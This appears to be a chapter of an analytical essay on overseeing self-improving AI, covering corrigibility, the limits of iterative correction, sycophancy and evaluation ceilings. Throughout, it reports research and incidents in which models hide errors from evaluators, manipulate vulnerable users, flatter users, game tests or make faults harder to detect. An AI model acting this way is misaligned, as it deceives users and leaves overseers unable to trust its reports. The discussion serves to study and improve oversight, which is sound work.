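The guarantee in Proposition 4 depends on four things:

- The person sees the full state of the world. She also has to know which attributes matter most to her at that point.
- The system wastes nothing. It may sacrifice one thing for another that the proxy counts, but it does not destroy things for a negligible gain.
- Change is slow relative to correction, so that the system cannot leave the safe neighbourhood before she steps in again.
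- The system leaves correction possible. It does not stop her from changing the proxy or switching it off.

The payment company's coding agent could fail any of these conditions. The company's engineers see the changes it proposes but little else of what it does. It could waste a month of transaction records by deleting them to make one test pass. If it has permission to edit its own training code, it could also change how it handles the engineers' corrections, perhaps without anyone intending it.

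Self-improvement makes the third condition especially hard to meet. If the safe neighbourhood stays the same size and the system changes things twice as fast, engineers have to correct it twice as often. If weekly corrections are just enough today and the system's rate of change doubles every three months, then in a year engineers would need to correct it about every ten and a half hours. There is some evidence that human review is already falling behind.

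### Abilities that the model leaves out

The model covers things that people value and might lose, not abilities that nobody asked for. In the model, an efficient robot never raises an attribute outside its proxy, because that would use resources for no reward. This rules out cases like the coding agent's password-finding, a by-product that earned no reward and perhaps used no resources.

Adding "the agent cannot find our passwords" to the list of things the company values would not bring the ability under the guarantee, because the engineers cannot see that attribute, just as they cannot see the community's well-being.

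To deal with a dangerous gain, as with a loss, overseers must be able to see it, have time to respond and have a way to act. But the mathematical assurance that regular correction produces gains doesn't extend to this case, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results can't show that correction would reveal the password-finding.

### Getting help from the previous version

The model assumes that the system allows people to correct it. If a system helps to build its successors, each version has to pass this property on to the next. In *Corrigibility* (2017), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that this may be easier than it sounds. He calls a system corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built it correctly, fix their mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control.

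Christiano argues that an ordinary agent would want its successors to share its own preferences. If those preferences are a distorted version of what its overseers want, the successors will inherit the distortion. A corrigible agent would want its successors to share the overseers' preferences instead. It might have only a rough idea of what those are, but it needs little understanding to know that the overseers would want that idea to improve. Small errors should therefore shrink from one version to the next. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than on a balance beam, because a small misstep does little harm.

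If he is right, corrigibility could help with abilities that nobody thought to test for, as long as the system notices them. For example, a corrigible coding agent that noticed its new search tool could find passwords would tell the engineers, because it would know they would want to hear about it.

Christiano has also proposed a way to train such systems, called iterated amplification, in which overseers get help from each model in checking the next. In its simplest form, it works like this:

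1. A person answers questions with help from the current model, Mᵢ. Together they form a more capable system, Amp(Mᵢ).
2. Training produces the next model, Mᵢ₊₁, by making its answers as close as possible to those of Amp(Mᵢ).
3. The person inspects Mᵢ₊₁ with help from Mᵢ before relying on it, and the cycle starts again.

The overseer's abilities grow along with the system's. Christiano thinks the system's values may drift as it becomes more capable, but he expects it to keep noticing and correcting the drift unless the drift is large enough to damage its corrigibility.

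An older model can help people inspect its successor only if the two are similar enough, so a training method that advances in large jumps would leave people without that help. The two models might also share a blind spot, which the older one could not help find. In the first few rounds, the model is too weak to help much, so people have to be able to inspect it more or less unaided.

Christiano describes his argument as informal. He accepts that some small changes could still turn a corrigible system into something very different, and that a system that has learned to be corrigible may stop being so in unfamiliar conditions. He suggests that developers deliberately search for such conditions during training.

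### Keeping a person in the loop

Another argument for human involvement applies whether or not the system is corrigible. Control engineers call a system "closed-loop" if it observes the results of its actions and adjusts, and "open-loop" if it just carries out a plan. A closed-loop system can improve itself, but an open-loop system needs a person to improve it, and that person can ask whether each improvement is a good idea. This is a reason to restrict AI systems that improve themselves, or train other systems, without a person in the process.

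A broad rule of this kind would cover much more than advanced AI. Chemical plants, self-driving cars and some heating systems already use closed loops, and their engineers keep them safe partly by limiting how far and how fast they can adjust. These limits resemble the condition that a system change slowly relative to correction, so a narrower rule might restrict the size and speed of an AI system's changes to itself.

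Having a person in the loop also guarantees only that someone has an opportunity to object, and that person may see no reason to.

### When the visible problems run out

Max Harms, another AI alignment researcher, makes a claim close to Christiano's. He proposes building AI systems whose only goal is to be corrigible. Such a system would have no other goal to protect, so he expects an almost corrigible one would help its makers correct it further and become truly corrigible over time.

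Gillen's *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* criticises both versions of the idea. Gillen agrees that repeated correction would quickly deal with the problems engineers can detect. But he argues that the process would then "run out of fuel", because it needs visible problems to work on and the most important ones would not be visible yet.

He compares it to building a new kind of cargo ship when you can test it only on a lake. Leaks and poor handling show up at once, and you can fix them. But the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and no test on the lake will show whether it can. Shipbuilders have to work out how the ocean differs from the lake and strengthen the ship accordingly. They can do this because they can estimate the force of the waves and test how strong each part is.

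A self-improving AI system may help with many large research projects, learn from them and redesign parts of itself with the engineers' approval. It may also think about its own habits and drop some of them. Suppose it behaves well only out of something like habit, which it would abandon after examining it closely. Tests on the earlier version would accurately show that version's good behaviour, but not whether the behaviour would last.

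Gillen thinks AI developers are in a much worse position than shipbuilders because they have no good theory of how training will affect behaviour in very different conditions. When they see bad behaviour, the easiest remedy is to train against examples of it. The behaviour goes away, but they cannot tell whether they have removed the cause or taught the system to pass their tests. If they have only taught it to pass, they have also lost the evidence of a problem. He thinks help from the system itself would not change this much, because even an honest system would be guessing about how it will behave after changes that have not happened yet.

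In terms of the equation for interventions, Gillen expects the recognition rate for these faults to be close to zero, so a fall in corrections would not be evidence that the faults had gone away.

One reader asked Gillen why a system could not notice a problem while it was emerging and report it before the problem affected its willingness to report. Gillen conceded that this could sometimes happen, for example if the system gradually came to think that its overseer knew less than it did. But he thinks most such changes would be fast, because someone who realises that a habit is working against them usually changes their mind about it at once. The reader pointed out that people often take years to give up a habit they no longer endorse, and that they tend to lose religious faith in stages. Gillen accepted the point about religion. The disagreement matters for oversight because a slow change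 leaves time for correction that a sudden one may not.

Another reader argued that more capable systems could do more of the work of aligning themselves, so the process need not run out. Gillen answered that he was concerned with how well people can steer the process, not how much work was available. For measurement, this seems right. A system that corrects itself may well become safer, but its overseers will know this only if they can check the corrections.

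Gillen concludes that this approach is almost certain to fail. He argues convincingly that some flaws could survive every available test, but he has weaker support for his confidence that they would do so in practice. He bases that confidence on imagining flaws that would pass the tests and roughly judging how likely each one is. He acknowledges that someone who sets out to think of flaws may overestimate the risk.

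### Cases where iteration fails

*Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, examines when engineers can't rely on their usual cycle of trying something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Wentworth begins with two familiar possibilities. A system's abilities might suddenly jump, so that people have to get the design right the first time, or the system might behave well in order to deceive them. Most of the essay is about cases where the cycle fails without a sudden jump or deception.

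Wentworth gives the example of a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on her dashboard. They find it easiest to stop the program from reporting errors, so she sees fewer problems while customers have as many as before. He argues that training on human feedback has the same effect, because it rewards a system for faults that people overlook.

In another case, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for his garage. The generator works perfectly, and he publishes the plans without thinking to ask whether people could easily turn it into a bomb. They could, and the AI would have told him so if he had asked. This is very similar to the coding agent's password-finding. Repeatedly testing whether the generator works as a generator would never lead him to ask that question.

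An overseer who relies on an AI to suggest which questions to ask may be unable to check its answer. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder, which looks to him like a strange ritual with manure. One AI tells him the powder will explode, and another says the ritual lets people see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right, and the only experiment that would settle it involves mixing explosives on the advice of an AI he may not be able to trust. Iterated amplification faces the same difficulty if the older model reports something about the newer one that the overseer cannot check.

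Problems can also take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and the harm to people's health became clear only after decades of widespread use. Self-improvement makes such delays worse for overseers, because by the time a problem appears, the system may be several versions past the one that caused it.

Wentworth argues that people should concentrate on cases where iteration fails, because humanity will probably survive the others anyway. A commenter objected that iteration can also partly work. Training on human feedback fixes some problems and hides others, the commenter argued, and the fixes could determine whether humanity survives. Wentworth replied that such cases are rare, because companies will fix the problems that customers and engineers notice without any special research. For oversight, the commenter's point seems stronger. A record that reveals half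 of a system's faults is much better than no record, unless correction has made the other half harder to find.

*Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022) replies that if iteration fails, theory may not do much better, because when people reason for a long time without testing their conclusions, errors accumulate until the reasoning is worthless. People should therefore try to create conditions in which iteration can work. The payment company might do this by running each new version of its agent in a copy of its systems with fake passwords, where a dangerous ability could appear without doing harm. This would help with abilities that appear quickly and that people would recognise when they saw them.

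Harms replied to Wentworth in the essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* He imagines a project that starts with an AI of roughly human ability that mostly behaves corrigibly. The AI runs in thousands of copies and thinks in human-readable text, and security staff and researchers examine it constantly. Harms believes that trying to develop it into a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail. He disagrees with Wentworth only about whether we can already be sure it would fail.

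He gives rough odds for three dangers: a 25% chance that a jump in abilities brings disaster, a 50% chance that deception does, and a 70% chance that confusion about what corrigibility means does. If these are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11%.

Harms describes these numbers as thinking out loud. They are useful mainly for showing how little success he expects, even though he is the more optimistic of the two.

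Part of his hope is that a roughly corrigible AI would search its own mind for flaws and report them. Wentworth responded that training can reward an AI for saying things that sound like the result of such a search, but cannot directly reward the search. Pretending to search may well be easier, and people would find it very hard to tell the difference.

Harms compared this to teaching algebra. A student who gets the answers right might be cheating or might have learned only a few tricks. But a teacher can set harder problems, leave the room or ask for an essay on the principles. Each test the student passes makes it more likely that she understands, though the teacher can never be certain. Wentworth was not persuaded. When people cannot measure something directly, he said, they tend to measure something easier and assume the two are correlated. Often, he said, they have misunderstood the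 situation so badly that they do not know whether a good result should raise or lower their confidence.

Researchers could settle part of this disagreement by giving a model a known flaw, training it to report its flaws and seeing whether it reports that one. They would know the right answer in advance, which an overseer normally does not. According to Wilbin's summary of an interview with Harms, almost no one has tested his proposal in practice, and there are no benchmarks or training runs.

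## How correction can push faults out of the corrector's sight

Correction can make the remaining faults harder to find, even if the system has no tendency to hide anything. Training on human approval removes the faults that people notice but not the others, and it rewards faults that make the work look better. The correction record therefore tends to improve faster than the system's behaviour.

Suppose that of every 100 changes the payment company's coding agent proposes, 20 have an obvious fault and 10 have a subtle one. The engineers catch 90% of the obvious faults and 10% of the subtle ones, so they reject 19 changes. Training then removes 90% of the obvious faults and none of the subtle ones. Now 12 changes in 100 are faulty, and the engineers reject about 3. Rejections have fallen by 85%, but faults have fallen by only 60%. The engineers still catch the same share of each kind of fault,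 but their overall recognition rate has dropped from 63% to 23% because most of the remaining faults are subtle.

The outcome could be worse if the agent learns to make a program carry on silently after an error that used to crash it. If half of the obvious faults that disappear become subtle ones in this way, 21 changes in 100 are still faulty, but the engineers reject fewer than 4.

A system trained to deceive less might also learn to deceive better. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean because he hid his doping so well.

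### When training strengthens a fault

Whether training removes a fault or spreads it depends on how the fault affects the reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual name for training on people's ratings or comparisons.) Let g be 1 if an answer has the fault and 0 if not, let r be its reward, and let β measure how hard training pushes towards high rewards. When β is small,

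change in the rate of the fault ≈ β × Cov(g, r) = β × p(1 − p) × (r₁ − r₀).

Here p is how often the model had the fault before training, r₁ is the average reward of its faulty answers, and r₀ is the average reward of its other answers. If people notice the fault and mark it down, r₁ is below r₀ and the fault becomes rarer. If they don't notice it, the two averages may be about equal and the fault stays. If they like the faulty answers better, r₁ is above r₀ and the fault becomes more common.

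A slight preference among raters for agreement can make a model agree much more often. Suppose a model agrees with users' false beliefs 30% of the time, and agreeing always earns 0.5 more reward, which means raters prefer the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons. By the exact version of the formula, the model will agree 41% of the time after training with β = 1 and 54% with β = 2.

Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for picking the highest-scoring of several answers. A self-improving agent does something close to this when it drafts several edits to its own tools and keeps the one that scores highest. If one edit in ten suppresses error messages, and such edits always score highest, an agent that drafts eight edits at a time will keep one of these in 57% of rounds.

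In the paper's experiments, reward gaps between agreeing and correcting were common, and the models' behaviour drifted in every configuration tested. The paper also derives a penalty for agreement, which is the smallest adjustment to the reward that stops sycophancy from growing. But developers can apply such a penalty only to a fault they have already named and can detect.

### What an evaluator who sees only part will reward

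An evaluator can approve of faulty behaviour because she cannot see the fault. The designer in the earlier example did not account for an attribute she could not see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers an evaluator who knows she is missing something and guesses what it is. She sees part of what happened in each episode, such as a log file, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers the episode she expects to have gone better. With enough of these choices, ordinary training favours the policy with the highest J_obs, the value its behaviour appears to have, regardless of its true value J.

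Let Ē⁺ be the average amount by which a policy's episodes look better than they are, counting zero for those that don't, and let Ē⁻ be the average amount by which they look worse. Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy π with a reference policy π_ref:

- **Deceptive inflation:** Ē⁺(π) > Ē⁺(π_ref) and J_obs(π) > J_obs(π_ref). The agent looks better, and the evaluator overrates it more.
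- **Overjustification:** Ē⁻(π) < Ē⁻(π_ref) and J(π) < J(π_ref). The evaluator underrates the agent less, but its work is worth less.

Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything.

In their main example, an agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and may now try to install CUDA, a software package. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with a command that discards error messages. In the version worked out here, a failure hidden this way subtracts 6, because the user dislikes not hearing about it. If the log shows only the driver, the evaluator cannot tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. Her "suspicion" is the probability she gives to a hidden failure when she sees such a log.

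| Chance of success | Suspicion | Plan | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| 50% | 50% | Try, showing errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 50% | Try, hiding errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 90% | Stop after the driver | 1 | −4.4 |
| 10% | 90% | Try, showing errors | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 10% | 90% | Try, hiding errors | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the chance of success is 50%, the best plan is to attempt the task and show any errors. But when the agent hides a failure whose true value is −5, the evaluator thinks −5 and 1 are equally likely, so she rates it −2. Hiding errors therefore looks best to her, and training selects it. In this case of deceptive inflation, an overseer who charted her ratings would see them rise from 3.5 to 4.5 as the agent learned to hide errors, while the true value fell from 3.5 to 3.

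The agent stops benefiting from hiding errors only when the evaluator's suspicion exceeds five-sixths, but making evaluators more suspicious can cause another problem, called overjustification. When the next installation has only a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after installing the driver. But stopping looks like a cover-up to an evaluator with 90% suspicion, so training selects the installation that will probably fail, because it leaves a log she can trust.

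For the broad class of cases where what happened fully determines what the evaluator sees, Lang and colleagues prove a result about policies that look best but aren't. If training produces such a policy, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any truly best policy that does not also look best.

If the evaluator knows exactly how the agent behaves and reasons perfectly about it, her guesses are right on average, and the gap between appearance and truth closes. This is hard to achieve when the agent keeps changing, because the level of suspicion that suited last month's version may be wrong for this month's.

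Developers could instead allow for the evaluator's beliefs when they infer what she wants. If they know those beliefs, her choices determine the true objective, up to an added constant, exactly when

ker **B** ∩ im **Γ** = {0}.

The matrix **B** converts the true values of episodes into the values the evaluator expects, and im **Γ** is the set of all values that a reward function could give to episodes. The condition rules out any change to the objective that affects what the evaluator wants without affecting her choices. The CUDA example fails this condition because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages, so her choices reveal only an average of the two cases. The condition holds in a similar example where the agent chooses between brief and detailed logs.

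Lang and colleagues tried this on four small simulated problems where ordinary training failed every time. Allowing for the evaluator's beliefs gave the best policy in three. One of those successes was luck, since the theory predicted that the objective would remain ambiguous. They also prove that when the condition holds, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred objective. Developers would still have to find out what evaluators believe, and nobody has a belief about every detail of a complicated system. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only the features that matter to the evaluator, an approach that *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops mathematically.

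### Does training make errors more convincing?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on people. They trained models with about seven billion weights, which is small by current standards, on two tasks. One was to answer a two-choice question about a long passage and argue for the answer. The other was to write a Python program.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was a general model fitted to votes on a public site where users compare chatbots, and the other was a task-specific model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. They had found in a pilot study that the people who would judge the programs mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

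Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering then had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. None of the judges knew whether an output came from before or after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
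| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely rose. The last column, which covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, implies that the share of wrong programs recognized as wrong fell from about 70% to 52%. At those rates, rejections of wrong programs would fall by about a quarter even if the programs did not improve.

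The evaluators worked at least as hard on the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But its wrong programs were harder to follow and could pass every test an evaluator wrote. In the reading task, the trained model made up more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found serious problems with the reading task. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The model in training saw so little of each passage that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. When Chandna and colleagues re-ran the original experiment, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

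They then repeated the training with the general reward model, using a newer language model that could read whole passages and reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they hid the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not test the task-specific reward model in this way or repeat the study with human evaluators.

Wen's team replied, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to represent people with no time to check a long document. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper never mentions this. The reading results are therefore poor evidence about well-run training, but better evidence about training in which whoever gives the reward cannot check the answer, a case close to the one Lang and colleagues analyse. The criticism weakens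 the programming result less. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if flaws like this explained most of the effect.

They also accept that rewarding approval gives models an incentive to mislead, and note that this has already caused problems in products trained on user reactions. In an earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate those users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. On average, a random sample of 100 conversations would include only two with a vulnerable user.

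### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a milder form of this problem with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. OpenAI gives its account of what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before release, the update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off but did not explicitly identify sycophancy. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time.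 OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and released the update.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In a first statement, excerpted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The user trial was a weak check because it partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the update had just begun to reward. A model that had learned to win approval would do well on that measure whether or not it had become more useful. The trial also measured side-by-side preferences and usage, but a flattering model might do well on those too. However, OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and thinks the new reward may have caused the fault in combination with other changes. The fault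 was also easy to see once the model was in wide use, and OpenAI acted within days.

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, to offer some users early access, and to block releases over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement and the metrics look good. This last commitment matters most for a fault nobody has named, because no test for it will exist. It may also be the hardest to keep, since a tester's vague unease is easy to overrule with good metrics.

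### Giving evaluators help

One response is to give evaluators an assistant, usually another model, that criticises the work, breaks it into smaller parts, writes tests for it or argues against it. Such help could raise the recognition rate, but Wen and colleagues note that few studies have tested it on subtle, misleading errors, where evaluators need it most.

Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, as an automated detector of flawed programs. Other researchers had built a similar probe for a model they deliberately trained to write flawed programs, and it distinguished flawed programs from sound ones almost perfectly. On Wen and colleagues' models, the probe did little better than guessing. A method that finds deliberately planted flaws may therefore miss flaws that arise unintentionally in training.

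An assistant can also mislead the evaluator. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when participants weren't told whether answers were correct, AI assistants had a much larger effect than human persuaders (26 percentage points) or fixed hints (20 points). The participants earned nothing extra for being right and may have cared little about the questions, so a professional reviewer might be harder to sway. But if developers train an assistant on whether evaluators like its criticisms, it has the same incentive to please that the original model had.

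Evaluators could also ask the agent about what they cannot see, but Lang and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to get a model to report its knowledge reliably.

### Letting evaluators see more

The re-run by Chandna and colleagues directly supports a simpler response. The biggest difference between learning almost nothing and reaching 72% accuracy was whether the models could see the passage.

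Evaluators can also wait to see the consequences before giving a rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a shopping assistant that knew the details of three products. The customer, played by a larger model, had to rely on what the assistant said. When the customer rated the assistant straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily through training, but the true value of the purchases fell below zero, making them worse than buying nothing. In one case the assistant told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options were 8K, when none were.

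Liang and colleagues then had a model simulate the result of each purchase and showed the customer that result before she gave her rating. With this change, satisfaction and true value rose together. The simulation runs without access to the conversation, so the assistant cannot improve its rating by raising false hopes. The method can therefore help even when the simulation is inaccurate. In a separate study, it improved real users' satisfaction and their results.

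But a simulation can reveal only the consequences its designers include. The researchers had listed resolution among the features, so this one could show that a television was not 8K. A simulation of the coding agent's work might show whether payments went through but nothing about passwords. Reviewers also run out of time. An engineer who receives ten times as much of the log but still has only ten minutes to read it may see no more of what matters.

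### Keeping some feedback out of training

A company can also set aside some feedback and never train on it, like a held-out test. OpenAI's expert testers played a similar role, and they were the ones who sensed a problem.

Keeping some feedback out of training is not enough if the people who give it overlook the same faults that the training reward fails to penalize. Wen and colleagues did not train their programming model on the evaluators' verdicts, but the evaluators still mistook faulty programs for correct ones. The reward used simple tests to imitate the evaluators' own checks, so a program that earned it was likely to pass those checks too. Reserved feedback is more useful when it comes from people who can see more than the usual reviewers. Lang and colleagues mention combining many easily collected judgements based on partial information with a few harder-to-collect ones based on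 full information.

The payment company could pick 200 of the agent's changes at random and have an engineer spend a day checking each. If 12% of all changes were faulty and the engineers found every fault in the sample, they would probably report a rate between about 7.5% and 16.5%. Even this imprecise estimate would show that the ordinary rejection rate of 3% greatly understated the share of faulty changes. The audit would take 200 days of engineers' time, so the company could not repeat it for every weekly version.

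Karnofsky suggests using random audits in training as well, with an extra penalty for wrong answers that people would otherwise have believed. This would make misleading work less rewarding, but the agent would also learn from the auditors, so their findings would gradually become a less independent measure. The company could train on half the audits and keep the other half for measurement, though this would make the estimate less precise.

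Reserved ratings can also be unreliable for reasons unrelated to training. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often rate things they have no settled opinion about and make one up on the spot. It reports that, in two collections of ratings, leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. A company that reserved ratings like these could judge the same model very differently depending on whose ratings it kept.

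## Improvement that scores do not register

Audits and reserved ratings can show that a system has more faults than its ordinary record shows. They are less help when a system has become more capable than its scores show, because there may be no fault for an auditor to find. The system may already have the highest possible score, or the new ability may come from something the test leaves out. Gains are hardest to see in the improver, the part of the system that proposes changes, because an agent can get better at improving itself while its score on ordinary tasks stays the same.

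### A scale with a ceiling

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model try the same tasks, and fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success at each length. In early 2026 it put Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

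To estimate a model's horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Suppose a set of tasks has five that take about 16 hours and nothing longer, and a model solves four of the five. Its true success rate at that length could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 96%. If the rate is 38%, the model's horizon is below 16 hours. If it is 96%, the horizon is above 16 hours, but the results give almost no idea how far above. A model with twice the horizon and one with ten times the horizon might both solve all five tasks. METR could measure longer horizons by adding longer tasks, but skilled people would have to spend days on each one to establish how long it takes.

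### Points without a fixed size

Scores can also mislead well below the ceiling, because nobody knows how much capability a point represents. If capability were proportional to time horizon in hours, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress combined, since it added nearly seven hours to a total of about five. On a logarithmic scale, the same step is a little more than one doubling, and nobody can tell from the data which scale is right.

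Ordinary benchmark scores have the same problem. A model might go from 40% to 50% by learning one simple trick and need a real advance to reach 60%, or the other way round. The value of each point also depends on the task. For a payment system, going from 99% to 99.99% reliability could matter more than all the improvement up to 99%. But a model that finds one important scientific result in 100 attempts is already useful.

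Composite indices try to supply a common scale. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number for each model, its Epoch Capabilities Index, by fitting

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With α_b = 1, a score of 27% puts a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% puts it level, and 88% puts it two units above. The size of these steps depends on the chosen curve, which stretches the differences between scores near the top. On a test of 100 questions, going from 98 right answers to 99 raises the capability estimate as much as going from 50 to 67. The numbers on the scale are also a convention. Epoch put GPT-5 at 2.7 and later at 150 because it had changed how it set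 the scale.

People who build such indices can answer that no single benchmark's ceiling matters much when harder benchmarks overlap with it, and that other reasonable curves would leave the broad trend about the same. They can also say that fitting all the models and benchmarks together separates a better model from an easier test, but this works only if every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape. Without that assumption, the fit shows which models are stronger but not by how much. Benchmark designers also choose tasks that distinguish the models available at the time, so different measures can share a distortion. This may partly explain why both Epoch's index and METR's time horizon showed progress speeding up in 2024.

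For oversight, it is often enough to know which version is better. If version 12 of the payment company's coding agent scores higher than version 11 on a test that neither has mastered, it is probably better. But if the company promises a full security review whenever a new version gains ten points, the change in ability that triggers a review may be small in one month and large in another.

### Gains outside the tested model

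Developers usually test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that such testing is becoming less adequate as more progress comes from what people do with a finished model. The group, mostly at Google DeepMind, describes gains from inference, systems and assets.

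An inference gain comes from giving a model more computation when it answers, so that it can reason for longer or try more often. With one such method, a small open model from the Qwen family performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. Repeated attempts help especially when success is easy to check. Suppose a model finds a working password in 10% of attempts. It would score 10% on a test that allows one attempt per case, but someone who let it try 20 times and could check each password would succeed in about 88% of cases, if the attempts are independent.

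A systems gain comes from the tools, prompts, memory or teams of agents around a model. Google DeepMind built Big Sleep by joining a language model to a code browser and a debugger. Goemans and colleagues call it the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a security flaw still unknown to the software's makers. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. The agent raised one Qwen model's score on Polyglot, a programming benchmark, from 50.8% to 93.3% without changing the weights. Part of this gain reflects the tasks the agent practised on, since the gains on two other benchmarks were 10.0 and 13.3 points. But the scaffold also worked with another company's model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 96.9% on Polyglot with it. DeepSeek could hardly have tested its model with this scaffold, because other researchers had evolved it for the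 Qwen model.

An asset gain comes from something the testers did not have, such as classified data or a private list of software flaws. The payment company's assets are its own systems and internal documents, and with them the agent may be able to do things that no outside tester could have seen.

Goemans and colleagues also discuss models that keep learning after release. Most models don't yet do this, partly because learning new tasks tends to make them forget old ones. A model that did could pass its tests and then drift away from the tested version. Cursor already comes close to this by retraining Composer every few hours, although it tests each new version before release.

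Developers try to anticipate this by testing with the best scaffold they have. But others may find a better one later, building it costs little compared with training a model, and anyone can copy the design. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest asking what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, since nobody can establish its absolute limit. They accept that the underlying model might remain the main constraint. The gap between tested and achievable performance is a particular problem for a self-improving agent, because the agent edits its own scaffold and memory. By month six, the payment company may be running an agent that shares only its weights with the one the developer tested.

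### An agent that edits its own code

A company could find many of these gains by testing the complete agent with its tools, memory and a generous budget. Gains in the agent's ability to improve itself are harder to find, because their effects appear in later versions. Whether ordinary scores reveal them depends on an assumption behind one of the best-known self-improving systems.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, took the name from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Since such proofs are impractical, their system tries changes and tests the results. It starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of the versions it produces. Each round works like this:

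1. The system picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children.
2. A reasoning model usually reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes a general improvement.
3. The parent edits its own code to make that improvement, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on ten tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. It adds the child to the archive if the child can still edit code, even if its score is lower than the parent's.

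Keeping weak versions allows a change that looks useless at first to prove useful later. An agent with score s and c children is chosen as a parent with probability proportional to σ(10(s − 0.5)) / (1 + c), using the same σ as above. An agent that scores 50% and has nine children is therefore about as likely to be chosen as one that scores 20% and has none.

The agent ran on a language model whose weights never changed. Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from Python software projects, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system did better than a version in which the original agent made all the edits, and better than one without an archive.

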